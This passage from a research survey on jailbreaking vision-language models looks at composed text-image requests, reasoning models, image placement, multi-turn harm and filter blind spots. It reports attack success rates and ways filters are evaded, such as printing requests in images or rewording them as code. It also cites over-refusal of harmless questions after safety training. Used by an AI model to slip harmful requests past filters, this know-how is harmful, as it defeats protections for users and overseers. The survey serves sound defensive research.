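The link between which channel a model trusts as evidence and how easily it is jailbroken is much weaker. Lee, Yoon and Kim found that moving harmful instructions into images raised the attack success rate by an average of 7 points on three open models. They attribute this to models treating text and images inconsistently, but they did not test whether a model's preference for one channel as evidence predicts the size of the rise. The rise was largest for LLaVA (9.3 points), although the LLaVA models in their other tests trusted typed text most. Three models are too few to settle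 the question, but this result does not support the idea that trusting images as evidence makes a model easier to jailbreak with them.

Composed requests also differ from the conflicts in these studies because the image supplies something the text leaves out, rather than contradicting it. Even a model that strongly prefers text has to use the image to find out what the request is about. The same model may judge the request's safety mainly by its harmless wording, and then give a harmful answer that depends on the image.

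The study of cross-modal safety drift gives this explanation some support. With the same picture, innocent wording moved Qwen3-VL-8B much less towards refusal than harmful wording did. But no published study appears to have measured both a model's reliance on text and its handling of composed requests in the same experiment, so we don't know whether the models that rely most on text are also the easiest to jailbreak with such requests.

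## Does better instruction-following make the problem worse?

People often ask a VLM to work something out from an image and then use the result. A user might photograph a handwritten recipe and ask for a shopping list for ten people, or upload a wiring diagram and ask what to check first. Developers train models to complete both steps. Many multimodal jailbreaks have the same structure, except that the model works out a harmful meaning and then acts on it.

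With images, following instructions and refusing harmful requests can become competing objectives. The typed instruction calls for finishing the task, while safety training favours a refusal, and the reason to refuse may only become clear after the model has done part of the work. A model that follows instructions better could therefore also be better at completing a harmful task.

### Finishing the task first

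Azulay and colleagues tested attacks that told the model to interpret the images before carrying out the task. In early trials without this instruction, models often described the images literally or went off topic. The instruction therefore both helps the model understand the request and gives it a task to finish, and we can't tell from these attacks how much each effect contributes.

The wording of the task also affects how often models refuse. D'Incà and colleagues found that every model they tested refused fewer MM-SafetyBench requests when given a neutral prompt. This fits with competing objectives, but a neutral prompt may also lack the harmful words that trigger a refusal.

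Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, built 2,676 requests, each with two to four images, in which the harm emerges only when the model works out how the images and text relate. They then read the harmful answers to see how the models had failed. In the most common failure, the model seemed to put solving the task ahead of safety. Other answers mentioned safety but still gave the harmful procedure.

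The researchers also measured attention entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its attention on a few tokens and high when it spreads it widely. With several images, harmful answers had lower entropy on average than safe ones, which they interpret as a possible sign that the model focuses too much on the task. This is only a correlation, and the model may attend differently when writing a set of instructions than when writing a refusal, because the two are very different kinds of text.

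### Understanding a request and complying with it

To give a harmful answer, a model has to understand the request and then comply with it:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of understanding × chance of complying once it understands

Suppose a weak model understands 30% of disguised requests and complies with 60% of those, so attacks succeed 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time. A stronger and more careful model understands 90% and complies with 30% of those, so attacks succeed 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time. The stronger model is half as likely to comply with a request it understands, but it gives harmful answers more often. To match the weak model's 18%, it would have to comply with only 20% of the requests it understands.

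A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's failure to understand the attack rather than its safety. Azulay and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, caution that the failed attacks in their own results may reflect limited visual reasoning, because many responses were misunderstandings.

However, better understanding can raise the success rate only until the model understands nearly every request. After that, the rate depends almost entirely on how often the model complies.

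The results from Chen and colleagues let us estimate how often a model understands a request and how often it complies when it does. They had a language model sort the harmless responses into types, one of which was misunderstanding. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 46.5% of requests. Misunderstandings also made up 46.5% of its harmless responses, or about 25% of all responses. It therefore understood about 75% of the requests and complied with 46.5 / 75, or 62%, of those. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

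| Model | Harmful answers | Requests understood | Compliance once understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5% | 75% | 62% |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 74.7% | 95% | 79% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 78.2% | 98% | 80% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.4% | 98% | 83% |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 85.3% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 39.2% | 98% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | over 99% | 15% |

Kimi-VL-Thinking and Skywork-R1V3 are reasoning versions of the models listed just above them. Better understanding accounts for about 2.5 of Kimi-VL-Thinking's 3.5 extra points, but only about 1.2 of Skywork-R1V3's 3.9, and greater compliance accounts for the rest. GPT-5.1 understood almost every request and still gave far fewer harmful answers than the others, so a model can understand these requests well without being easy to jailbreak.

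It isn't always clear whether a model understood a request. Most of the open models' harmless responses were classed as "clever evasion", meaning that the model supposedly understood the request but gave only general information. Some of these models may have failed to work out what the user wanted. If we count every clever evasion as a misunderstanding, both Kimi models complied with about 98% or 99% of the requests they understood, while GPT-5.1 complied with about 17%.

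The test may also overstate how vulnerable some models are compared with others. While building it, the researchers tried each request on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and revised those that didn't produce a harmful answer. This favours requests that work on open models of that generation.

### The same model with and without thinking

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that an ordinary model cannot deliberate first, because its first tokens begin its answer. In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse can form anywhere in the chain of thought. The model therefore has more time both to detect harm and to work out how to complete the task.

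Li and colleagues tested both Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking version, which show one of the largest differences. Given a harmful picture and a neutral question about the steps of the activity it showed, the ordinary version refused 93.4% of the time and the thinking version 50.8%, although they refused harmful typed requests almost equally often. Both versions refused 17.5% of the time when the picture was harmful but the question was harmless and unrelated to it.

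The thinking version therefore differed most when the question asked it to act on the picture, as we would expect if reasoning made it focus more on the task. But some of the pictures were ambiguous, so the thinking version may have read them innocently and given harmless steps. The result also comes from only one pair of models, so it can't show what reasoning does in general.

### Reasoning models compared with their bases

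Studies of more pairs have mostly found that reasoning models are less safe than the models they came from. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five multimodal reasoning models with their four base models and reported average attack success rates of 59.5% for the reasoning models and 28.2% for the base models. The researchers call this loss of safety a "reasoning tax".

However, the average harm scores given with these rates match the study's results for plain typed requests, not those for its image attacks. The table shows each model's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 5, across ten topics in MM-SafetyBench. The first number in each cell is for the base model.

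| Reasoning model | Plain typed requests | Attacks using images |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

In four of the five models, the score rose much more for typed requests than for attacks using images, partly because the attacks already worked well on the base models. Better image understanding can't explain the rise for typed requests. A more likely cause is that the extra training eroded the base models' refusals. Fang and colleagues describe Mulberry-Llama as an exception that became safer, but it did so only for typed requests and became less safe under attacks using images.

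*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reasoning models with their base models on three jailbreak tests. The attack success rate rose by an average of 11.5 points. It rose by about 30 points for LLaVA-CoT but hardly changed for MM-Eureka, a reasoning version of InternVL2.5-8B. This wide range does not fit a general rule that reasoning makes models unsafe.

Results were more mixed on SIUO, which tests composed requests, where harm emerges from combining text and image. R1-Onevision's safety score fell by 12.6 points, but Kimi-VL-Thinking's rose from 25.0% to 35.9%. Kimi-VL-Thinking also became more vulnerable to *FigStep*, an attack that gives the model a task to complete. The attack's success rate rose from 80.4% to 87.0%.

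The chains of thought suggest one reason why detecting harm may not be enough. In some examples, the model detected the harmful intent but then treated the request as educational or humorous and answered it. On *FigStep*, five reasoning models gave an unsafe answer after a safe chain of thought in between 29% and 47% of responses. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a text-only study, reports a similar pattern inside many poorly aligned reasoning models, where the internal refusal signal is strong during reasoning but drops sharply at the last tokens before the answer.

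### Switching thinking on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with its base doesn't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of extra training. Some models let users turn thinking on or off without changing the weights, which gives a cleaner test. The available comparisons of this kind use only text:

- *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points in four small Qwen3 models.
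- *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested larger Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% on the 8B model, 32.3% to 35.6% on the 14B model and 30.9% to 41.5% on the 32B model.
- *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models less safe but made mid-sized ones safer.
- *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found changes of at most 1.5 points in how often Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined requests.

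The measured effect of thinking on Qwen3-32B ranges from a rise of more than 10 points in harmful answers to almost no change in refusal, so it must depend heavily on the requests or on how researchers score the responses. Most of the increases are also much smaller than the gap between reasoning models and their base models in *SafeMLRM*, which again suggests that extra training caused much of that gap.

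*DeepSight* (2026) compared 13 VLMs and found an average safety rate of 56.3% for reasoning models and 53.8% for the others. The paper argues that reasoning helps a model check text and images against each other. But the two groups contained models from different companies, so differences in safety training could easily explain the 2.5-point gap.

### Reasoning about safety

A model can use its chain of thought to work out how to complete a task or whether it should. Lou and colleagues trained two reasoning models on examples that included reasoning about whether the request was safe. They also trained versions on the same requests and safe answers without the reasoning. The table shows attack success rates for *FigStep* and MM-SafetyBench, where lower is better, and safety scores for SIUO, where higher is better.

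| Model and test | Before | Safe answers only | Reasoning and safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, *FigStep* | 72.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| R1-Onevision, MM-SafetyBench | 79.6% | 16.4% | 21.8% |
| R1-Onevision, SIUO | 17.3% | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-CoT, *FigStep* | 84.8% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-CoT, MM-SafetyBench | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-CoT, SIUO | 27.0% | 67.7% | 74.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the safe answers alone. Adding the reasoning helped with *FigStep* and SIUO but slightly worsened results on MM-SafetyBench. Lou and colleagues say deeper reasoning sometimes led the model to treat an MM-SafetyBench request as neutral.

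Structured reasoning has also improved safety without making a model less helpful. In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write down what it perceives, reason about it and reach a decision before answering. Its safety score rose from 53.2 to 86.3 and its helpfulness score from 52.9 to 80.8, while its general ability stayed about the same. The training used about 30,000 examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety data rather than the structure.

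Other methods change how a model reasons about a request. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) introduces SafeThink, which intervenes in the first few steps of the chain of thought and reduced attack success by up to 57.6% across six multimodal reasoning models. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that having models use an external image tool while reasoning cut jailbreak success by about 30% in relative terms.

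*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) reports that having models describe the picture before answering often made them less safe, although the effect on Qwen3-VL-32B was very small. Explicit safety guidance helped much more. On one of the study's three scales, 65.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses received the lowest score when it described the scene first, compared with 15.4% when it received the guidance.

Safety training for reasoning models can also cause over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7B reasoning model on text alone. Both always refused when the harmful aim was stated openly, but they refused less reliably when they had to piece it together from fragments. The two versions also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

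To check whether a model refuses because it has worked out the harm, researchers can change only the evidence that makes a request dangerous and see whether the response changes. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) made 2,452 variants this way from 1,181 combinations of text and image, and also asked models which evidence they had relied on. They concluded that the VLMs they tested were not reliably safe for the right reason.

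## Why does the order of text and image matter?

At least one model refuses the same request more or less often depending on whether the image comes before or after the text, so its refusals don't depend only on content. The order of processing inside the model can also matter, if the model settles whether to refuse before it works out what the request means. The order of turns in a conversation can matter too, if the harm becomes clear only after several harmless turns.

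### A token can use only what comes before it

A VLM's backbone normally uses causal attention, in which each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) notes that this limit applies to image tokens as well as text tokens.

Suppose a prompt contains two image tokens, I1 and I2, and two text tokens, T1 and T2. The table shows which tokens each one can attend to.

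| Token | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | I1 | T1, T2, I1 |
| I2 | I1, I2 | T1, T2, I1, I2 |
| T1 | I1, I2, T1 | T1 |
| T2 | I1, I2, T1, T2 | T1, T2 |

If the image comes first, the backbone processes it without information about the question, but the text tokens can use the whole image. If the text comes first, the image tokens can use the question, but the text tokens can't use the image. In a composed request with the text first, the model therefore can't identify the item while it processes the words "the item in the picture". It has to connect that phrase to the item later, while processing the image tokens or the closing markers of the chat template.

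Whether the text or the image comes first, the last token of the prompt can use both, so no information is missing when the model starts its answer. But the model may use that information less well in one order than in the other. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, gave five open models the same images and harmless questions in both orders. On one of their tests, NaturalBench, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% on it with the question last and 27.0% with the question first. Three other models also did worse with the question first, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything.

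The order made no real difference to Gemma 3 27B. It was the only one of the five models whose backbone lets the tokens within an image attend to each other in both directions, but it was also the largest, so the researchers can't tell which of these mattered.

One experiment tested why order matters by preventing the position where Qwen3-VL-8B starts its answer from attending to different parts of the prompt. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the question had almost no effect and blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. So when hundreds of image tokens separate the question from the answer, the model relies more directly on the image and less on the question.

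If the same thing happens with a harmful typed request, the words that normally trigger a refusal may have less influence. But Abhinandan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show this.

### Moving the image to the end of the user's turn

In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) tested how the image's position affects responses to harmful requests. They stated each request openly in the typed text and put the image either in its usual place at the start of the user's turn or at the end, just before the model's answer. They judged the responses by searching for stock refusal phrases and, separately, by using Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects unsafe text. The table shows attack success rates for 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests.

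| Model and judge | No image | Usual place | End of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusal phrases | 22.12% | 55.58% | 87.69% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama Guard | 26.73% | 59.04% | 85.00% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, refusal phrases | 0.58% | 5.38% | 5.96% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama Guard | 0.77% | 6.15% | 7.69% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, refusal phrases | 6.35% | 2.50% | 5.38% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, Llama Guard | 5.77% | 1.35% | 3.65% |

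By the first judge's scoring, moving the image made the attack succeed on 167 more requests with LLaVA-1.5, but only three more with Qwen2-VL. Phi-3.5-vision was more cautious with an image than without one, and moving the image to the end removed much of that caution. The results were nearly identical whether the picture showed firearms or flowers, so the effect did not depend on the image being harmful.

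Even on LLaVA-1.5, the size of the effect depends on the requests and the judge. On 200 HarmBench requests, the search for refusal phrases showed a rise from 67.5% to 91.0%, while Llama Guard showed one from 70.5% to 74.5%, or only eight requests.

Shayegani and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training that always uses the same prompt layout. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, because the model can still read a request in an unfamiliar layout but has not learned to refuse it there. Other research from 2025 found that models can often understand scrambled inputs that their safety training handles less well.

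Distance is another possible cause, since moving the image to the end puts all its tokens between the request and the answer. The request must still have affected LLaVA-1.5's responses, because Llama Guard rated most of them unsafe, but it could have had less influence on whether the model refused. One test would be to replace the image after the request with the same amount of neutral text. If LLaVA-1.5 still refused less often, distance would probably be part of the cause.

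The researchers also found that successful attacks moved the model's hidden states away from the refusal direction. This doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because we would expect the same movement whatever prevented the refusal.

### Training on varied layouts

If models fail because they learned to refuse in only one layout, training on several layouts should help. Shayegani and colleagues took about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests and used most of them to train each model. The requests appeared in eight layouts, which had either no image or an image in one of three positions, each with the user and assistant roles normal or swapped. The right response depended only on the request's content.

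Training reduced LLaVA-1.5's average attack success rate on AdvBench from 75.04% to 2.60%. This average covers both judges and every layout except the plain typed request, including those with swapped roles, so it doesn't measure the effect of image position alone. With the image at the end of the user's turn and the roles unchanged, the attack success rate as judged by Llama Guard fell from 85.00% to 3.27%.

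These results show that refusals don't have to depend on where the image is. They are weaker evidence that varied layouts caused the improvement, because the training also added thousands of refusal examples. LLaVA-1.5 improved even on plain typed requests, where Llama Guard's figure fell from 26.73% to 4.23%. The main comparison was with the original models, not with models trained on the same requests in the usual layout. The tests also used the same eight layouts as the training, so we don't know how well the protection works with others.

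The side effects of training differed between models. Qwen2-VL kept its accuracy on questions about images, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 67.9% to 63.1%. After training, LLaVA-1.5 also refused 4% to 7% of harmless instructions, depending on the layout, compared with 1% to 4% before. These instructions did not sound harmful, so they are not a demanding test of over-refusal. On Phi-3.5-vision with the image in its usual place, Llama Guard's figure rose slightly, from 1.35% to 3.46%.

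### Can users of hosted models choose the order?

Developers who send requests to hosted models can often choose where the image goes. Anthropic tells developers that Claude works best when images come before text, but still performs well when they come after it or between parts of it. AWS gives similar advice for its Nova models, and in its example request the developer arranges images, documents and text in an ordered list. People using a chat app may have less choice, because the app assembles the message.

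A hosted service normally adds the markers between turns itself, which should prevent users from making some of the more damaging changes to the prompt. For example, when Shayegani and colleagues put the image inside the part of the prompt reserved for the model's answer, Llama Guard's figure for Qwen2-VL was 31.73%, compared with 6.15% when the image was in its usual place. Someone who runs an open model controls the whole prompt and can make this change.

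No published study appears to have tested how image position affects newer hosted models' responses to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues' blank-canvas experiments varied whether an image was present and what it looked like, but not its position in the prompt. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines whether an instruction's position affects refusal, but it uses questions that the image can't answer rather than harmful ones. The large effect on LLaVA-1.5 is a poor guide to current models, since the same change had little effect on Qwen2-VL, released a year later.

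### Does the harmful meaning form too late?

Azulay and colleagues suggest that some image-based attacks work because the model decides whether to refuse before it combines the clues into a harmful meaning.

Suppose a 36-layer model settles whether to refuse by layer 20 and works out what a picture implies only at layer 25. It would base its decision on the request's harmless appearance, but the later layers could still use the harmful meaning to write the answer.

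The evidence for this idea comes from pictures in which a harmless object replaced a dangerous one. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name the object in one word and examined its hidden states with the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at a middle layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the layers that seem to represent meaning, words for the dangerous object remained probable, while words for the harmless object became much less probable and recovered only in the last layer. The altered pictures also produced a much weaker refusal signal in the late layers than openly harmful pictures did.

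The model therefore seems to have inferred the dangerous object from its surroundings, but this doesn't show that it did so too late to refuse. The dangerous meaning may already have formed by the late layers, where the refusal signal was weak. In that case the model failed to refuse despite having the information in time, as in the recognise-but-fail-to-refuse hypothesis. Naming an object is also a different task from answering a harmful request. Azulay and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

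Late formation also can't easily explain an entire harmful answer. In their attacks, Azulay and colleagues told the model to interpret the images before carrying out the task. If the model writes down its interpretation, the harmful meaning is then in the text, and every layer can use it before the model starts the task. Late formation might explain why the model didn't refuse at the beginning, but not why it continued. Competing objectives could explain that, since the model has already begun to cooperate.

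To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would need to measure, in the same requests, the layer at which the harmful meaning forms and the last layer at which it can still trigger a refusal. They could find this last layer by strengthening the signal for harm at one layer at a time and seeing where this stops triggering refusals. There may well be such a limit, because D'Incà and colleagues found that the effect of adding a text refusal direction depended on the layer. If the hypothesis is right, the harmful meaning should form after the limit in successful jailbreaks and before it in refused requests.

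A stronger test would be to copy the meaning that forms in a later layer into an earlier one. If the model fails to refuse because that meaning forms too late, it should start refusing, while a random change of the same size should have little effect.

### Harm that emerges over several turns

Causal attention also applies across a conversation. If a user uploads a picture in the first turn and reveals a harmful aim in the third, the picture's tokens can't attend to the text that reveals it, so the model has to connect the two in later tokens.

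There is fairly little evidence on how well models do this. *DailySafe* (2026) notes that research on multi-turn conversations with images has mostly tested perception and reasoning rather than safety. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 models on 10,000 samples and found that attacks were more likely to succeed as harmful dialogues became longer. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) also describe risk as building up over a conversation, and they collected 4,484 labelled dialogues to train a model that checks for it.

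*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which the user's harmful aim emerges late with ones in which it is clear from the start. Each conversation had three user turns about a realistic image. In the late version, the first two turns were harmless and the third revealed the aim. In the early version, the user stated the aim first and then asked questions that would be harmless on their own.

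The researchers asked each of 15 models to pick the user's aim from four options, and had GPT-5 mini score the models' responses for safety from 1 to 5. A model could lose points for refusing before the harm was clear or for helping afterwards. The table gives results for six models on the harmful conversations, with late harm first and early harm second.

| Model | Harmful aim identified | Safety score |
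|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.8% → 94.3% | 3.40 → 4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% → 96.0% | 4.32 → 4.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.2% → 94.5% | 3.90 → 4.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1% → 84.5% | 2.25 → 3.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% → 76.2% | 2.42 → 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 50.1% → 80.0% | 2.49 → 2.27 |

Fourteen of the 15 models identified the aim more often when the user stated it first, but only nine got a higher safety score. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, became much better at identifying the harmful aim but slightly worse at responding safely. Identifying the user's aim is evidently not enough for a model to respond safely.

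The two versions use different dialogues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The early version also states the aim openly, while the late one may only imply it, so explicit wording could explain much of the difference. Some of the higher safety scores may also reflect general caution. On matching conversations with harmless aims, Qwen3-VL-32B's helpfulness score fell from 3.53 in the late version to 2.78 in the early one. GPT-5.2's rose from 3.82 to 4.15, so its safety improved without a loss of helpfulness.

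The difficulty also arises without images. Liu, Kim and colleagues replaced the pictures in the conversations with text descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.2 90B were less cautious with the descriptions than with the images, whether the harm emerged early or late.

Adding a defensive prompt to Qwen3-VL-8B raised its safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 when the harm emerged late and from 2.87 to 4.05 when it came first, with little change in helpfulness. But when the harm came first, the model identified the harmful aim only 54.0% of the time, down from 76.2% without the prompt. The prompt seems to have made the model more careful without improving its understanding of the conversation.

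A better-controlled experiment suggests that an extra turn does not by itself weaken refusals. Tian and colleagues sent seven models the same 202 harmful requests with images, either immediately or after an earlier exchange. After a text-only exchange, the attack success rate changed by at most 8 points on every model. After a harmless task in which the model used an external image tool, the rate fell by 7 to 23 points.

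On Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, the rate was 36.1% for immediate requests, 35.6% or 38.1% after text-only exchanges, and 23.8% after the tool task. When the tool's image was replaced with an unsafe-looking picture, a harmless one or noise, the rate was between 24.8% and 26.2%, so the protection did not depend much on what the image showed.

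## Why do filters miss these requests, and where can they catch them?

A system with filters doesn't depend entirely on the model's refusals. But a filter can only detect harm in the material it receives, and in a multimodal jailbreak that material may be harmless.

| Filter | What it receives | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | The typed text | Harm that is only in the image, including printed requests |
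| Image classifier | The image | Harm in the typed text, or in what the user wants to do with the thing pictured |
| Text extraction and a text filter | The typed text and any words found in the image | Harm shown in pictures or symbols |
| Joint classifier | The text and image together | Harm that it fails to work out from the combination |
| Output filter | The model's answer | Harm that is clear only from the question or the image |

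A composed request can get past the first three filters even if they work perfectly, because its text and image are each harmless and there may be no printed words to extract.

### A worked example

Suppose a text filter misses 5% of openly harmful requests and an image classifier misses 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If a request is openly harmful in both its text and its image, and the filters make their mistakes independently, the share that gets past both is

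0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

A composed request looks harmless to each filter, so each stops it only as often as it stops harmless input by mistake. If these false-alarm rates are 1% and 2%, the share that gets past both is

0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97, or 97%

The same 97% of ordinary harmless requests get through, so the two filters don't distinguish composed requests from harmless ones at all.

Now add an output filter that catches 90% of the resulting harmful answers. If the model never refuses, a harmful answer reaches the user for

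0.97 × 0.10 ≈ 0.097, or 9.7%

of composed requests. The figure for openly harmful requests is 0.05%, so a composed request is nearly 200 times as likely to succeed.

The output filter provides almost all the protection here, but only if the answer reveals the harm. If the answer also looks harmless by itself and the output filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 96% of composed requests succeed.

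The 0.5% figure is also optimistic, because real filters often make the same mistakes. If the image classifier missed every request that the text filter missed, 5% of openly harmful requests would get past both.

### The same requests, typed and printed

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested three input filters on 100 openly harmful requests. They sent each request as typed text, then printed the same words in an image and replaced the typed text with a fixed, harmless sentence. The table shows how many requests each filter blocked.

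| Filter | Typed | Printed in an image |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text only) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text only) | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (joint) | 99 | 99 |

The text filters blocked none of the harmless prompts printed in images either. They never received the words, so these zero block rates don't measure how well the filters distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Text extraction should fix this failure. If the software reads the words correctly, the text filter receives much the same input as in the typed version. But extraction wouldn't help with a harmful picture, or with the requests that Azulay and colleagues encoded as symbols.

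WildGuard caught every harmful typed request, but the researchers' figures imply that it also blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 78 of 100 harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught fewer harmful requests but blocked only 1 of the ordinary harmless prompts and 10 of the harmful-sounding ones.

Rewording a typed request can also hide its meaning from a text filter. In one study, WildGuard blocked 98% of harmful requests in their original form, but only 28 to 30% when they were rewritten as computer code or formal logic. A filter in a real system receives only the rewritten version, so studies that test filters on the original requests make them look much better than they are.

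The same mistake can affect defences that use captions. In one, ECSO, the model checks its own answer and, if the answer seems unsafe, writes a new one from a caption instead of the image. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested ECSO, it appeared to reduce attack success by 8 to 38 points on the original requests but made no significant difference on the encoded versions.

### How well do image classifiers see harm?

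Studies of filters usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a filter's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful items that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter that catches 90% of harmful items and is right 78% of the time when it flags something has an F1 of about 84%. A filter that catches 78% and is right in 90% of its flags has the same F1. The score therefore doesn't show how many harmless requests a filter would block in real use.

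Some filters that accept images do very badly when they receive an image alone. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.25% on pictures of weapons and 18.75% on violence. Its makers designed it to check conversations about images, so pictures alone are a poor test of how well it does that. But a developer who used it as a stand-alone image classifier would get very little protection.

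Hateful memes were the hardest category for every model in that comparison, and none scored an F1 above 87% on them. A meme can combine harmless words with a harmless picture to insult a group of people. To detect this, a filter has to read the words, understand the picture and know something about the group.

### Recognising a concept and judging it unsafe

Developers can also use a general VLM as a filter by asking it whether an image is safe. The model must recognise what the image shows and then judge it correctly. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested these two steps separately on eight VLMs in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*. Their dataset, UnsafeConcepts, contains 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as sexual harassment and assault.

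In a recognition test, each model chose which of four concepts an image showed. Five of the eight models were right between 90% and 97% of the time. The other three, Qwen2-VL and two versions of InstructBLIP, scored between 45% and 61%, apparently because the wrong options distracted them.

To test judgement, the researchers asked questions such as whether the image was safe to view on social media. The models judged between 14% and 70% of the images unsafe. When the question named the concept in words, with a blank image attached, they judged between 81% and 95% of the concepts unsafe. LLaVA-7B, for example, recognised the concept in 93% of images but judged only 37% unsafe, compared with 94.5% of the named concepts.

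Qu and colleagues, who presented the study at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, conclude that most of these models recognise unsafe concepts but often fail to identify them as unsafe. The results support this, but the recognition test was easier because it listed the right answer among the options, whereas the judgement test required the model to pick out the concept unprompted. For one picture of cyberbullying, LLaVA-7B described the person and the laptop but did not mention the insult on the screen. The recognition scores also exclude the third of responses in which a model refused or chose no option.

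The wording of the question strongly affected LLaVA-7B's safety judgments. When the question described a risky use of the image, the model flagged 95% of images as unsafe. When it described an acceptable use, the model still wrongly flagged about 74%, twice the share it flagged when the question gave no particular context.

One possible reason is that descriptions of acceptable uses can contain alarming words. The researchers' example is a question about a documentary on extremist movements, and the model may have reacted to "extremist" rather than "documentary". This would fit the finding that typed words often trigger refusals more strongly than pictures do.

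All eight models are now old. Qu and colleagues also found that rewarding correct verdicts during training improved a model's judgement of images while preserving its general abilities.

### How accurate are joint classifiers?

Newer joint classifiers do much better on standard tests. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.8% on multimodal safety benchmarks for a classifier with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run with little compute. An operator describes a concern in ordinary language, and the classifier scores the text, the image or both against it. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) checks the image and question together with the model's reasoning and answer. It reports an average F1 of 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5. Each classifier's scores come from its own developers, and the tests differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the two.

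Adding image support to a filter doesn't seem to make it much worse at text. In tests reported by *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), Shieldstral scored 97.9% on typed HarmBench requests and the text-only Qwen3Guard scored 100%. On another set the two were almost equal, at 86.1% and 86.7%, and on a third Shieldstral led 81.6% to 68.2%.

Composed requests are much harder to catch. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,187 pairs of text and image as safe, borderline or unsafe, and label each part separately, then gave general VLMs the same task. The models were right about 90% of the time when the text, the image and the combination were all unsafe. When both parts were safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three labels.

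In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly. It failed at combining them, so better recognition of either one wouldn't fix those errors. Asking models to assess the image, the text and then the combination helped some weaker models but made almost no difference to stronger ones.

Palaskar and colleagues also scored 17 models on the simpler task of separating unsafe pairs from all others. The best had an F1 of 74.6%, compared with 91% for human annotators. These are general models from 2025 or earlier rather than specialised filters, so it is unclear how well the newest joint classifiers would do on the same pairs.

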